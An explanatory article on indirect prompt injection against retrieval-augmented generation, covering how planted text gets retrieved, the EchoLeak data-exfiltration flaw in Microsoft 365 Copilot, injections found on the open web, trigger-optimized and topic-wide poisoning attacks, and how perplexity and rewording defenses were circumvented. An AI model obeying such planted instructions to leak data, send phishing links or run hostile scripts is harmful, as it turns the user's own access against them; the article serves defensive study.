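# Indirect prompt injection against retrieval-augmented generation: attack tiers, fragmentation attacks and defenses

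## How retrieval-augmented generation works and where injected text enters

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers a question by searching a document store and putting the best-matching passages into a language model's prompt alongside the question. A language model alone can draw only on its training data, which ends at some date and leaves out a company's private files. With RAG, the operator can update the material behind the answers by editing documents, without retraining the model. Search engines, customer-support systems and in-house assistants use the technique.

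Anyone who can write to the store can also get text into the model's prompt. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that a model will later read, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of the user. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the field's central problem: the attacker never has to touch the model or the part of the prompt that the user sees.

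Suppose a company's help desk assistant answers employees' questions from a store of IT manuals, policy pages and closed support tickets, and anyone can open a ticket through a public web form. An outsider files a ticket that reads mostly like a complaint about the company's VPN (the encrypted connection for remote work) but includes a sentence telling the assistant to send anyone with login trouble to a phone number the outsider controls. A clerk closes the ticket, and the nightly import copies it into the store. A month later, an employee asks the assistant how to reset her VPN password.

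### Indexing the documents

*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) separates an offline indexing phase from the online phase that begins with a query. Indexing starts with a parser, which turns each manual, web page or ticket into plain text. Parsers tend to keep the characters and drop the formatting, so white text on a white background can come out looking like any other text.

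The system then cuts the text into chunks, the pieces of a document that it indexes, retrieves and places in the prompt as single units. It does this partly because the models used in the next step accept only a limited number of tokens (words or fragments of words) at once. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 512 tokens for one of these models. OpenAI's file-search tool for developers uses chunks of 800 tokens by default, each overlapping its neighbor by 400.

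With those settings, a 2,000-token ticket becomes four chunks, and a sentence near the middle appears in two of them. Any stretch of 400 tokens or fewer fits entirely within at least one chunk, so the outsider's single sentence would stay intact. It may not share a chunk with the discussion of VPN passwords, though, which matters when the chunks are ranked.

Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (256 in OpenAI's default). Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. A database stores each vector with a link to its text. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides the pipeline into eight steps and places attacks on the integrity of the store at this one, where documents become stored vectors. In 42 of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classify, the attack acts first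 on the stored content, but only 4 of the 56 defense papers in the same survey present defenses that work mainly at that point.

### From the question to the prompt

When the employee's question arrives, the system embeds it with the same model and compares the result with every stored vector. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a query vector $u$ and a chunk vector $v$,

$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

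which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the two vectors, not on their lengths. The retriever sorts the chunks by this score and passes on the top-k, the k chunks that rank as most relevant. Some systems add a keyword search, and OpenAI's tool runs both kinds and also rewrites the user's query first.

Top-k selection has no fixed score threshold; a chunk is retrieved only if it scores higher than the k-th best of the other chunks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 10 and the tenth-best legitimate chunk scores 0.58. A chunk of the planted ticket that contains both the VPN complaint and the instruction might score 0.62 and be retrieved, while a chunk that contains the instruction among unrelated remarks might score 0.41 and be left out. In a store with hundreds of good pages on VPN passwords, the tenth-best score would be higher, and neither chunk might be retrieved.

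Many systems then apply a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved chunks by reading each one together with the query. The retriever compares vectors that the embedding model computed separately, which is fast enough for millions of chunks. Reading the query and chunk together is more accurate but takes more compute, so the reranker processes only the shortlist. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as a cut from the top k chunks to a smaller top m, and finds that rerankers rank passages higher when they are coherent on their own and answer the question. For the help desk, that favors the official reset guide over a rambling complaint. But a reranker can also help an attacker by moving a planted chunk from the bottom of the shortlist to the top.

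The surviving chunks and the question now go into one prompt, together with the developer's standing instructions (such as "answer from the passages below"). The developer sees these as separate parts, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* says that even a chat with distinct speakers is converted to one sequence, often with special control tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), developers intend such markers to signal that system instructions outrank the user's messages, and that text from outside tools should inform the answer without commanding anything. That ranking is a convention that developers try to instill through training. The passage from the planted ticket still reaches the model through the same channel and in the same form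 as the developer's own instructions.

A database can avoid this problem by accepting a query's structure and the user's values separately, so that a value never becomes a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, since they only predict the next token from the text so far. He concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they did SQL injection, and should plan for the remaining risk. His description of the prompt is hard to dispute, but his conclusion is a forecast about a technology that is still changing.

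In the last step, generation, the model produces its answer token by token, conditioning each token on the whole sequence so far. The answer may give the employee the steps from the reset guide or the outsider's phone number.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction, while in an indirect one, someone else plants it where the system will retrieve it when a user asks an innocent question. The employee in the example did nothing unusual, and the outsider never had an account on the assistant. If the ticket had only given a wrong phone number for the IT department, with no instruction, the attack would be knowledge poisoning, which means planting false or misleading claims so that the model gives a wrong answer.

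The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early discussion assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect version in February 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so fetching an untrusted page resembles running untrusted code. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, then running on GPT-4, and on applications they had built themselves. In one case, the Edge browser's chat sidebar picked up instructions that were on a web page but invisible to human visitors.

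Greshake and colleagues also distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker leaves text on a site or in a repository for a search to find, from active delivery, such as emailing the text to someone whose assistant processes incoming mail. The help-desk ticket has elements of both, because the outsider submits it deliberately but it has no effect until a question triggers its retrieval. Their qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it works, and later researchers have had trouble agreeing on what to count.

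### Measuring success

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attack meets its stated objective. Studies differ a good deal in how they define the objective and the trials. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, a 2026 benchmark, counts the queries on which the model follows an injected instruction, as judged by an automatic detector. Ye and colleagues tested an agent that summarizes web pages and counted a success only when the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server. For the help desk, a natural choice would be the share of relevant questions whose answer contains the outsider's number.

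These are different quantities, so a 40% rate in one study may describe a weaker attack than a 20% rate in another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger compare rates that do not measure the same thing. The literature review in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) notes that even under one definition, the attack success rate varies with the attacker's budget, the model's configuration and the wording of the prompt template.

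In RAG there is a further source of confusion, which is where in the pipeline the trial begins. For an attack that works by having the model follow a planted instruction, the end-to-end success rate is a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{intact}\mid\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{followed}\mid\text{present})$$

"Retrieved" means that at least one chunk of the planted document is in the top-k results. "Intact" means that the complete instruction is in the text that enters the prompt. Chunking happens earlier, during indexing, but it can lower this factor because the chunk that ranks well may contain only half of the instruction or none of it. In a fragmented injection, where the attacker spreads an instruction over several pieces, all the necessary pieces must reach the prompt. "Followed" means that the model carries out the instruction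 in its prompt. Each event requires the one before it, so multiplying the factors is exact and does not assume that the stages are independent.

Here is the help desk again, with invented numbers. Employees ask 1,000 questions about VPN logins. The planted ticket makes the shortlist for 300 of them, the instruction reaches the prompt whole in 150, and the model obeys in 120:

$$0.30\times0.50\times0.80=0.12$$

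A tester who pastes the ticket straight into the prompt and asks the same questions would skip the first two factors and report 80%. A second ticket might contain a less persuasive instruction, which the model follows only 40% of the time, but read so much like an ordinary VPN question that the first two factors are 0.90 and 0.80, for an end-to-end rate of 28.8%. The first ticket would look twice as dangerous as the second in the paste-in test, even though the second would succeed more than twice as often in the working system.

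Chang and colleagues found that most earlier evaluations largely bypassed retrieval, much like a tester who pastes malicious text into the prompt. Some had the user ask for a reply to the "latest email", which was the malicious one. Others used a corpus with a single malicious text in it, or required the user's query to contain special trigger words. When they placed malicious text that had not been optimized for retrieval in 11 standard search collections, ordinary queries never retrieved it, so the first factor was zero and the attack could not succeed, whatever the other two factors were.

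*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the stages separately in product search, where an attacker edits a product listing so that a shopping assistant will recommend the item. The retriever passed ten listings to a reranker, the reranker passed five to the model, and the model named three. The table tracks two of the paper's seven attacks through these stages, using 200 queries for each attack, keyword retrieval, and a target listing that ranked tenth before the attack. "Instruction override" adds a fixed command to the listing. "CORE-Reason" uses a language model to rewrite the added text repeatedly based on the target system's outputs. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

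| Attack | Retrieved | Reached the prompt | Recommended | Recommended when retrieval was guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 101 | 31 | 24 | 82 |
| CORE-Reason | 182 | 125 | 96 | 89 |

When a place on the shortlist is guaranteed, the two attacks succeed about equally often, with 82 and 89 successes. Through the full pipeline, CORE-Reason succeeds four times as often as the other attack. Among listings that reached the prompt, the success rate was 77% for both (24 of 31 and 96 of 125), so nearly all of the difference came from how many listings reached the prompt, before the model generated any text.

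That 77% overstates how often the model followed the injected instructions. The model named three products out of five, so a listing with no injection would have had a 60% chance of being named if the choice were random. The middle factor is incomplete because Yin and colleagues indexed short listings whole, which ruled out chunking errors. They also used a single model, Qwen3-8B, both to rerank and to answer.

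Placing the injected text directly in the prompt is still a reasonable way to compare how models treat an injection once they receive it, and it takes much less work than running the whole pipeline. However, it estimates only the last factor. A defender also can't safely treat the result as a worst case, because CORE-Reason did slightly better when its text had to be retrieved. Its rewritten text repeats the user's query, and the retriever ranks text higher when it overlaps with the query.

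## Who can plant text, what they want and what has been seen in practice

An attacker who wants to repeat the user's query in a planted text, as CORE-Reason did, must know roughly what the user will ask. How much an attacker knows depends largely on how they are able to write to the store.

### Attackers and what they know

A web author publishes a page and waits for a crawler or live search to find it. She usually knows nothing about the private systems that might index the page, but she can practice on public assistants. An email sender can choose the victim and needs only an address to put text in a mailbox that an assistant may later search. A customer who files a support ticket, like the outsider in the help-desk example, adds text to a document store about one company's products and can guess fairly well what users will ask. If the company also runs a public chatbot on the same store,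 he can ask it those questions and see whether the answers use his text.

Insiders are better placed than any of these attackers. An employee who can edit the company wiki has probably used the assistant, has seen which pages it cites, and knows what her colleagues ask. Her edits also look like internal content, so a rule that treats only outside material as untrusted would let them through.

Few of these people would know which embedding model or reranker the system uses, and outsiders rarely know the exact wording of a future question. Xu and colleagues separate attacks on a fixed set of known queries from attacks with a broader target, such as any future question about a certain company. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 31 have the broader target, but only 2 of the 56 defense papers and 1 of the 15 evaluation papers do. So most published defense results apply to an attacker who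 knows the question in advance, which a web author or email sender rarely does.

### What they can gain

Xu and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the three classical properties of information security. An attack on integrity changes what the system produces, as when the help desk gives out the outsider's phone number. An attack on availability makes the system refuse legitimate questions, as when a planted ticket marks VPN problems as off limits. An attack on confidentiality extracts protected material from the store. Any of these attacks can escalate into an unsafe action if the system can do things such as reset a password or issue a refund.

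Planting false claims, known as knowledge poisoning, can be enough to alter an answer, but an attacker who wants data sent out or a tool used will normally need to inject instructions. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) places both attacks at the stage where the operator builds the database. It counts data poisoning as the largest topic in the RAG security literature, at 28.4%.

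To steal data, the outsider also needs a way to get it out of the system, because the help desk's answer goes only to the employee. Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a channel through which data can leave. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft, but the outsider's phone number could still reach the employee.

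### Why agents raise the stakes

The pipeline described so far searches once and then answers. In agentic RAG, the model decides at each step whether to search, reason, call a tool or stop. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, formalize this as a policy $\pi$ that picks the next action $a_t$ based on a working memory $M_t$. After a search, the system adds the result $o_t$ to that memory:

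$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid M_t),\qquad M_{t+1}=M_t\cup\{o_t\}$$

A planted chunk retrieved in the second search therefore stays in memory for the third step and, unless the system prunes it, for every later step. It can influence which tool the agent calls and what the agent searches for next, which a chunk in a single-search system cannot do.

Repeated searching also gives the attacker more chances. If each search has a 5% chance of returning the planted chunk, the chance that at least one of ten independent searches returns it is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Searches within one task tend to be similar, so the real figure would probably be lower, but still above 5%.

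The damage depends on what the agent may do. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's post for the security company Forcepoint, describes an assistant that can only summarize pages as low-risk, and one that can send email, run terminal commands or make payments as a high-impact target. Some agents keep a long-term memory across sessions. Xu and colleagues list several attacks that plant records in this memory to affect later retrieval, planning or actions, so the original document could be gone by the time the harm occurs. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an injection may work without any direct input from the user.

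### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and the Office applications. Exploiting it did not require an agent with powerful tools, since Copilot could not send email on its own. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

Copilot answers an employee's question by searching what she has access to, including her mailbox, her files, internal SharePoint sites and her Teams chats. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who had no access to Copilot and no help from inside the company, and who could only send an employee an email containing text and no malware. Copilot searched external mail alongside internal documents, so sending the email was enough to write to the store.

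When the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot's search returned part of the hostile email, which went into the prompt with the company's own material. The email instructed the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the web address of an image. When the employee's browser displayed the answer, it automatically requested the image, and the request carried the data to the attacker's server. The label "zero-click" means that she did not have to click on anything, although she did have to use Copilot.

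*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. They did not know which embedding model Copilot used, or even whether it searched by vectors, so they used a long email covering many routine workplace topics. They expected the system to split the email into chunks that would match different questions. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but gives no retrieval rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often the full attack would have worked.

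Three of Microsoft's safeguards failed. A classifier that screens for injections missed the email, which read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. A filter that removes external links from Copilot's answers did not recognize one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service fetched outside addresses on request.

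A vendor can patch each of these, but Ravia argues that the deeper fault was what Aim calls an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. Ordinary access control does not catch this because each access looks legitimate on its own. The employee was entitled to read both the email and the internal files, and Copilot searched on her behalf. The outsider, who had no right to the files, could therefore exploit her access to them.

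Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published the vulnerability on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The copy of Microsoft's record in the vulnerability database GCVE has the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which fits Microsoft's statement that customers did not need to act.

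It is less clear what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming outside content, and that the patches reportedly added options to restrict its use of external communications. Those options may explain a contradiction between Aim's own accounts. Ravia writes that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, while Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* page says organizations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. Ignoring external email restores the boundary, but an assistant that cannot read customers' messages is much less useful. Aim's Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the long-term fix is to fundamentally redesign how agents are built, because they mix trusted and untrusted data. Aim sells protection against such attacks and benefits if the problem looks large, but David C's argument for the National Cyber Security Centre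 supports a similar conclusion.

Researchers showed that EchoLeak worked on a live product, but Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone else had used it, and according to Aim Labs, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. Whether it was the first is also disputable, because Willison describes it as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at the hostile content or could extract only restricted kinds of data.

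### How OWASP classifies the risk

The usual reference for classifying such flaws is the top-ten list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. Prompt injection is first on the 2025 list. Ravia considers it the best single label for EchoLeak, though he finds the category too coarse to guide defenses. Reddy and Gujral instead assign each step of the attack to a category from OWASP's 2023 list:

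| Step in EchoLeak | OWASP category (2023) |
|---|---|
| An outside email carries hidden instructions | Prompt injection |
| Copilot retrieves the email during an internal query | Excessive agency |
| The model puts an external link in its answer | Insecure output handling |
| The model outputs an image with an external address | Sensitive information disclosure |
| The answer omits any mention of the email | Overreliance |

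The second row is a loose fit, since Copilot was only doing its normal search at that point. But the breakdown is more useful to a defender than the single label, because it shows where a control other than an injection detector could have stopped the leak.

### What people are planting on the open web

Several security teams have looked for injections planted by people other than researchers. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold 2 to 3 billion web pages. Its team first searched for phrases typical of injections, which mostly turned up articles about prompt injection. The team then used Gemini to classify the intent of each candidate and reviewed the results by hand.

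Many of the real injections were jokes, such as hidden text telling an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted to improve AI summaries of their pages, some wanted assistants to recommend their business, and others wanted to keep AI agents away. One site contained text meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data and some crude commands to delete files. It found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

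Detections in the malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, published figures from its own monitoring. The most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Visible text was the most common way to deliver an injection (37.8%), so a defender who checks only for hidden text would miss a large share. Social engineering, which includes false claims of authority, was by far the most common way to get the model to comply (85.2%). Splitting an instruction across several elements of a page made up only 1.8%. Software that extracts the page's text joins these pieces before the model reads them, so this is a weaker technique than a fragmented injection.

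These shares are rough. Unit 42 gives no totals, and it reports the share of attempts to get past content moderation as 9.5% in its text but 5.5% in its chart. It also grades severity by what the attacker wanted, because it has little visibility into which attacks work. An instruction for an AI to delete its database is therefore rated critical even if no system that read the page had a database.

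The most clearly criminal case Unit 42 reported was a scam page selling "military" glasses. The page contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an automated ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad checker.

Sewani describes ten live sites with injected instructions to reveal a secret API key, delete files or make a $5,000 PayPal payment. The PayPal site is also among Unit 42's cases, so adding the two collections would count it twice. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique and writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he documents no system that carried out such an action. He also suspects that several sites share an attack toolkit, whereas Google attributes most of what it found to individuals running experiments or pranks. Google's explanation seems more likely for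 most of this material because, as Sewani notes, the stock phrases appear all over security blogs, where anyone could copy them.

The company Zscaler found two campaigns that look more deliberate than the work of most of the pranksters, who simply left text on a page. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the attackers first manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

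Google, Unit 42 and Sewani do not identify anyone who lost money or data to an injection. This offers limited reassurance, because a scan of web pages finds the planted text but not the assistants that read it. Evidence of a successful attack would more likely be in a company's logs or payment records. Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login, and no web crawl reaches the mailboxes, ticket queues and internal wikis that a company's assistant searches.

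## How a planted document gets retrieved

Text planted in a mailbox or ticket queue still has to outscore the k-th best legitimate chunk before a retriever that ranks by similarity alone will pass it on. To write this as an inequality, let $q$ be the query, $p$ the planted chunk, $E$ the embedding model and $s_k(q)$ the similarity between the query and the k-th best legitimate chunk. Leaving ties aside, a single planted chunk enters the top-k exactly when

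$$\text{sim}(E(q),E(p))>s_k(q)$$

because at most k − 1 legitimate chunks can then rank above it.

Suppose k is 5 and an employee asks the help desk how to reset her VPN password. With invented numbers, the best legitimate chunks might score as follows:

| Rank | Legitimate chunk | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | VPN password reset guide | 0.81 |
| 2 | VPN login FAQ | 0.78 |
| 3 | Remote-access policy | 0.74 |
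| 4 | Closed ticket about an expired VPN password | 0.71 |
| 5 | General password rules | 0.69 |
| 6 | Guide to the VPN phone app | 0.66 |

The planted ticket has to score above 0.69 to be retrieved. A score of 0.70 would put it in fifth place and push out the general password rules, while 0.68 would put it ahead of the phone-app guide but still too low to be retrieved.

The outsider can't calculate this threshold because he can't read the store, so he can only try to make his document score as high as possible for the questions he expects.

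### A trigger and an instruction

Chang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) built an attack around this condition. They divide the planted text into a "trigger fragment", which only raises the similarity score, and an "attack fragment", which carries the instruction. Despite these names, this is a retrieval-optimized injection (one with added text chosen to make it rank high for certain queries) and not a fragmented one, because the instruction stays whole.

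Their attacker can plant one item. He can't read the store or inspect the retriever or language model, but he can send text to the embedding model and get vectors back, as any paying customer of OpenAI's embedding service can. This lets him compute the left side of the inequality for any question he guesses and any trigger he tries. A standard black-box optimization method then improves the trigger using only these scores.

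Chang and colleagues also prove that deciding whether some trigger of limited length can clear a given threshold is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This offers defenders little protection, because the proof concerns worst cases in simplified embedding models and an attacker needs only a trigger that is good enough. Finding one took at most 150,000 requests to the embedding model per target query. This cost about $0.21 with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's model and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's, so triggers for 100 likely questions would cost about $21 at the lower price.

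The main retrieval test used 11 public search collections on subjects from finance to medicine, the largest with 8.8 million passages. For each of 100 queries per collection, the researchers added one planted item and checked whether it reached the top five results. The instruction alone never reached the top five. With a ten-token trigger, the planted item did so for 94.1% of queries on average. The paper's abstract reports "near-100% retrieval", which fits eight of the collections. Rates were lower for a set of COVID research papers (87.6%), a set of long arguments called ArguAna (77.5%) and the web passages of MS MARCO (74.0%). Shorter triggers did much worse, averaging 63.0% with five tokens and 28.4% with three.

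How well a collection resisted the attack depended on how closely the fifth-best legitimate document matched the query, which is $s_5(q)$ in the notation above. The collection's size did not predict resistance. In a medical collection where $s_5(q)$ averaged about 0.64, the attack always worked. In MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. Keeping several good pages on each common question therefore makes it harder for an attacker to get a planted document retrieved, though on MS MARCO this stopped only about a quarter of the attempts.

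### When no trigger is needed

The unoptimized text that never reached the top five was a bare command unrelated to the subject of the query. In a separate test of knowledge poisoning, Chang and colleagues planted false passages that were about the subject, without any trigger. These reached the top five for 56% of queries in one collection of questions, 46% in MS MARCO and 100% in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. The two tests used different embedding models, so they are not strictly comparable, but the large gap suggests that unoptimized text is more likely to be retrieved when it is about the subject of the query.

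An instruction inside a plausible on-topic document probably falls somewhere between these cases. The help-desk ticket and the EchoLeak email are both examples. Copilot retrieved the email even though its writers did not know how Copilot searched. A defender who looks only for strings of odd, optimizer-chosen words would miss both documents.

### Guessing the embedding model

Chang and colleagues built triggers for eight embedding models, using a collection of financial questions. The retrieval rate for the planted text was 100% with seven of the models and 90% with OpenAI's. Newer or larger embedding models gave no real protection against an attacker who had tuned the text to them.

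An attacker who has to guess the embedding model does worse, because triggers built on one model transfer unevenly to others. Triggers built on other models reached the top five results of OpenAI's model only 0% to 30% of the time, while those built on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across all eight models, including itself. Every individual figure published for this comparison is a multiple of ten, so each may rest on as few as ten queries. Chang and colleagues suspect that a successful attacker needs some knowledge of the embedding model, or a good guess.

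Most of the models also retrieved the planted document wherever the trigger appeared in it. When the trigger's tokens were scattered at random through the document, five of the eight models still retrieved it at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's model, which seems to weigh word positions more heavily, retrieved it only 6% of the time. An attacker can recover some of that loss by optimizing the trigger for a different position, so a filter that inspects only the start of each document is a weak safeguard.

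### From retrieval to a changed answer

Chang and colleagues tested whether models would follow a retrieved instruction by planting one to answer "Yes" to everything. They counted a success when a model answered "Yes" with the planted item in the store but not without it. The paper's text describes 11 language models, but its results chart has 12, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families.

Across the chart's 132 combinations of model and collection, the success rate ranges from 10% to 100% and averages about 65%. Only 25 reach 90% or more. The paper concludes that nearly any model "can be reliably hijacked" once the planted text is in the top five, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. If the planted text was retrieved about 94% of the time, as in the main retrieval test, the models followed it in roughly 69% of the cases where it was retrieved. Averages for individual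 models range from 35% for the smallest Llama to 83% for the smallest Qwen. Versions trained to follow instructions tended to be easier to hijack than versions without that training.

The best-known result comes from Chang and colleagues, who took one user's mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public archive of real company emails, and had a language model write ten questions based on that user's correspondence. They planted one malicious email per question. The assistant they tested could search the mail, send messages, list contacts and run code. The table gives the attack's success rates in percent against GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for four versions of the planted email. For the first version, the researchers skipped the search and assumed the email had been found.

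| Objective | Instruction only, search skipped | Question repeated | Trigger added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force the answer "Yes" | 4 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Put a phishing link in a reply | 77 | 38 | 66 | 84 |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 100 | 99 | 92 | 98 |
| Run a hostile script, one agent | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Run a hostile script, team of agents | 58 | 56 | 72 | 80 |

The hostile script sent out an SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. The abstract gives the success rate as "over 80%", but the published mean is 80%, with a standard deviation of 7 points over five repetitions. The rate applies only to a team in which one agent plans and others search, write code and run it. GPT-4o working alone almost never ran the script. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent running the code receives the script from a trusted teammate and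 never sees the email it came from. This explanation fits the numbers, but they did not test it separately.

Optimized retrieval can't explain the 80% either. In the team test, the email that merely repeated the user's question also reached the top five every time, yet it succeeded only 56% of the time. Adding the trigger must have changed what the agents did after they retrieved the email, perhaps because the email looked more relevant to the task. With ten questions and standard deviations as large as 18 points in the table, the smaller differences may be noise.

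Agents often reword a question before they search. When they did so in the test with the phishing link in a reply, the email that repeated the user's original question reached the top five results only 56% of the time, while the email with the trigger did so every time. The attacker evidently does not need the exact wording of the search, at least when the topic stays the same.

### Defenses that act on retrieval

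Chang and colleagues tested three defenses that try to keep the planted item out of the results. The first rewords the user's query before the search, so that a trigger tuned to the original wording no longer matches. This had little effect in most cases. The planted item's retrieval rate stayed above 90% in eight of the 11 collections, and the only large drop was on the COVID papers, to about 44%. Retrieval recovered when the attacker tuned the trigger to several rewordings at once. On MS MARCO, the rate reached 79.1%, higher than the 69.8% in the same experiment without a defense.

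Another defense measures perplexity, or how improbable a text is according to a language model. Triggers tend to be incoherent, and the planted items averaged 154.1, against 46.6 for ordinary documents, so a filter could have caught many of them. The researchers then made the planted text repetitive, and therefore easy to predict, which lowered its average to 14.4 and defeated any filter that flags only high perplexity. A filter that also flagged unusually low values might catch these items but would also flag legitimate boilerplate. The researchers did not test one.

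The remaining defense masks some of the words in each document before embedding it. Masking ten random tokens left retrieval at 100% on the financial questions. Masking exactly the trigger tokens reduced it, but a defender can't know which tokens those are. Many were ordinary words, and the most common was "business".

All of these results come from systems that rank by vector similarity alone. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither a reranker nor a search that also uses keywords. A trigger that suits an embedding model may share few exact words with the query, and a reranker may demote a chunk that reads poorly. Their rates are best read as estimates for simple RAG systems with an informed attacker, rather than for commercial systems in general.

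### If the attacker can't predict the question

Each trigger targets one question. The paraphrasing results suggest that a close guess at the question is often enough, but some attackers, such as most web authors, can't guess even that closely.

An attacker can get around this by changing the user's query. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who plants a few passages and can also add text to every query before it reaches the system, for example through a compromised browser plugin or proxy server. The added text contains a question the attacker chose and an instruction to answer it. The planted passages all support a false answer to that question. The altered query therefore resembles the planted passages, whatever the user asked.

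By default, Wang and colleagues planted five passages and the system retrieved five. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, planted passages made up 99% of the retrieved passages on average, so the model received almost no legitimate text. The attacker's false answer appeared in 96% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. PoisonedRAG, an earlier method that writes false passages for each known question and does not change the query, scored 80% to 100% in the same setup. The combined attack did better on seven of the eight models, by 4 to 16 percentage points, and tied on the eighth. A simpler attack, which planted fixed passages aimed at no particular question and did not change the query, scored 0%.

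The comparison with PoisonedRAG is uneven, though, because PoisonedRAG's attacker only needs to write to the store, while the other attacker must also sit between the user and the system. An outsider who can only file a ticket therefore can't use the second method. Someone who does have that access could often read the query and might be able to alter the answer directly, without planting anything. The second method also puts its instruction in the user's message rather than in a retrieved document, so it combines knowledge poisoning with something close to direct injection. Wang and colleagues note that it weakens when legitimate passages dilute the planted ones or when a model tends to refuse, and that a system could strip suspicious additions from queries.

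### Targeting a whole topic

*Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that targets every question on a topic without changing the query. The retrieval condition above leaves out the approximate indexes that many systems use because comparing a query with every stored vector is slow in a large store. A common type, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each vector to some of its neighbors and searches by following links toward closer matches. With 500,000 documents, this took 0.7 milliseconds per query, versus 70.5 for a full comparison.

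An approximate search visits only part of the store, so a high similarity score no longer guarantees that a planted chunk is retrieved. The chunk must lie on a path that the search follows, and then beat the k-th best legitimate chunk among those visited. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on Topic-FlipRAG, an earlier attack on whole topics. In a store of a million documents, the retrieval rate was 17.4 percentage points lower with the approximate index than with full comparison, even for the questions the planted texts were designed around. Studies that use full comparison may therefore overstate the danger to large systems.

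Unfamiliar questions weaken the earlier attacks much more. With 40 planted documents, Topic-FlipRAG placed at least one in the results for 93.7% of new questions on the topic when the store held 10,000 documents, but only 9.2% when it held 500,000. Chang and colleagues, however, found that size doesn't matter. The results probably differ because Chang and colleagues compared unrelated collections, using text tuned to the exact query, whereas Chen and colleagues enlarged the store around planted texts that fit each new question only loosely. A larger store is more likely to contain several legitimate documents that fit the question better than the planted ones.

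One attack plants a coordinated group of documents on a topic. Most address different kinds of question within the topic, and a few cover it broadly enough to resemble all the rest. The index tends to link these documents, so a search that reaches one can continue to others. The attacker needs to know that the system uses this kind of index, but does not need the users' questions or the embedding model.

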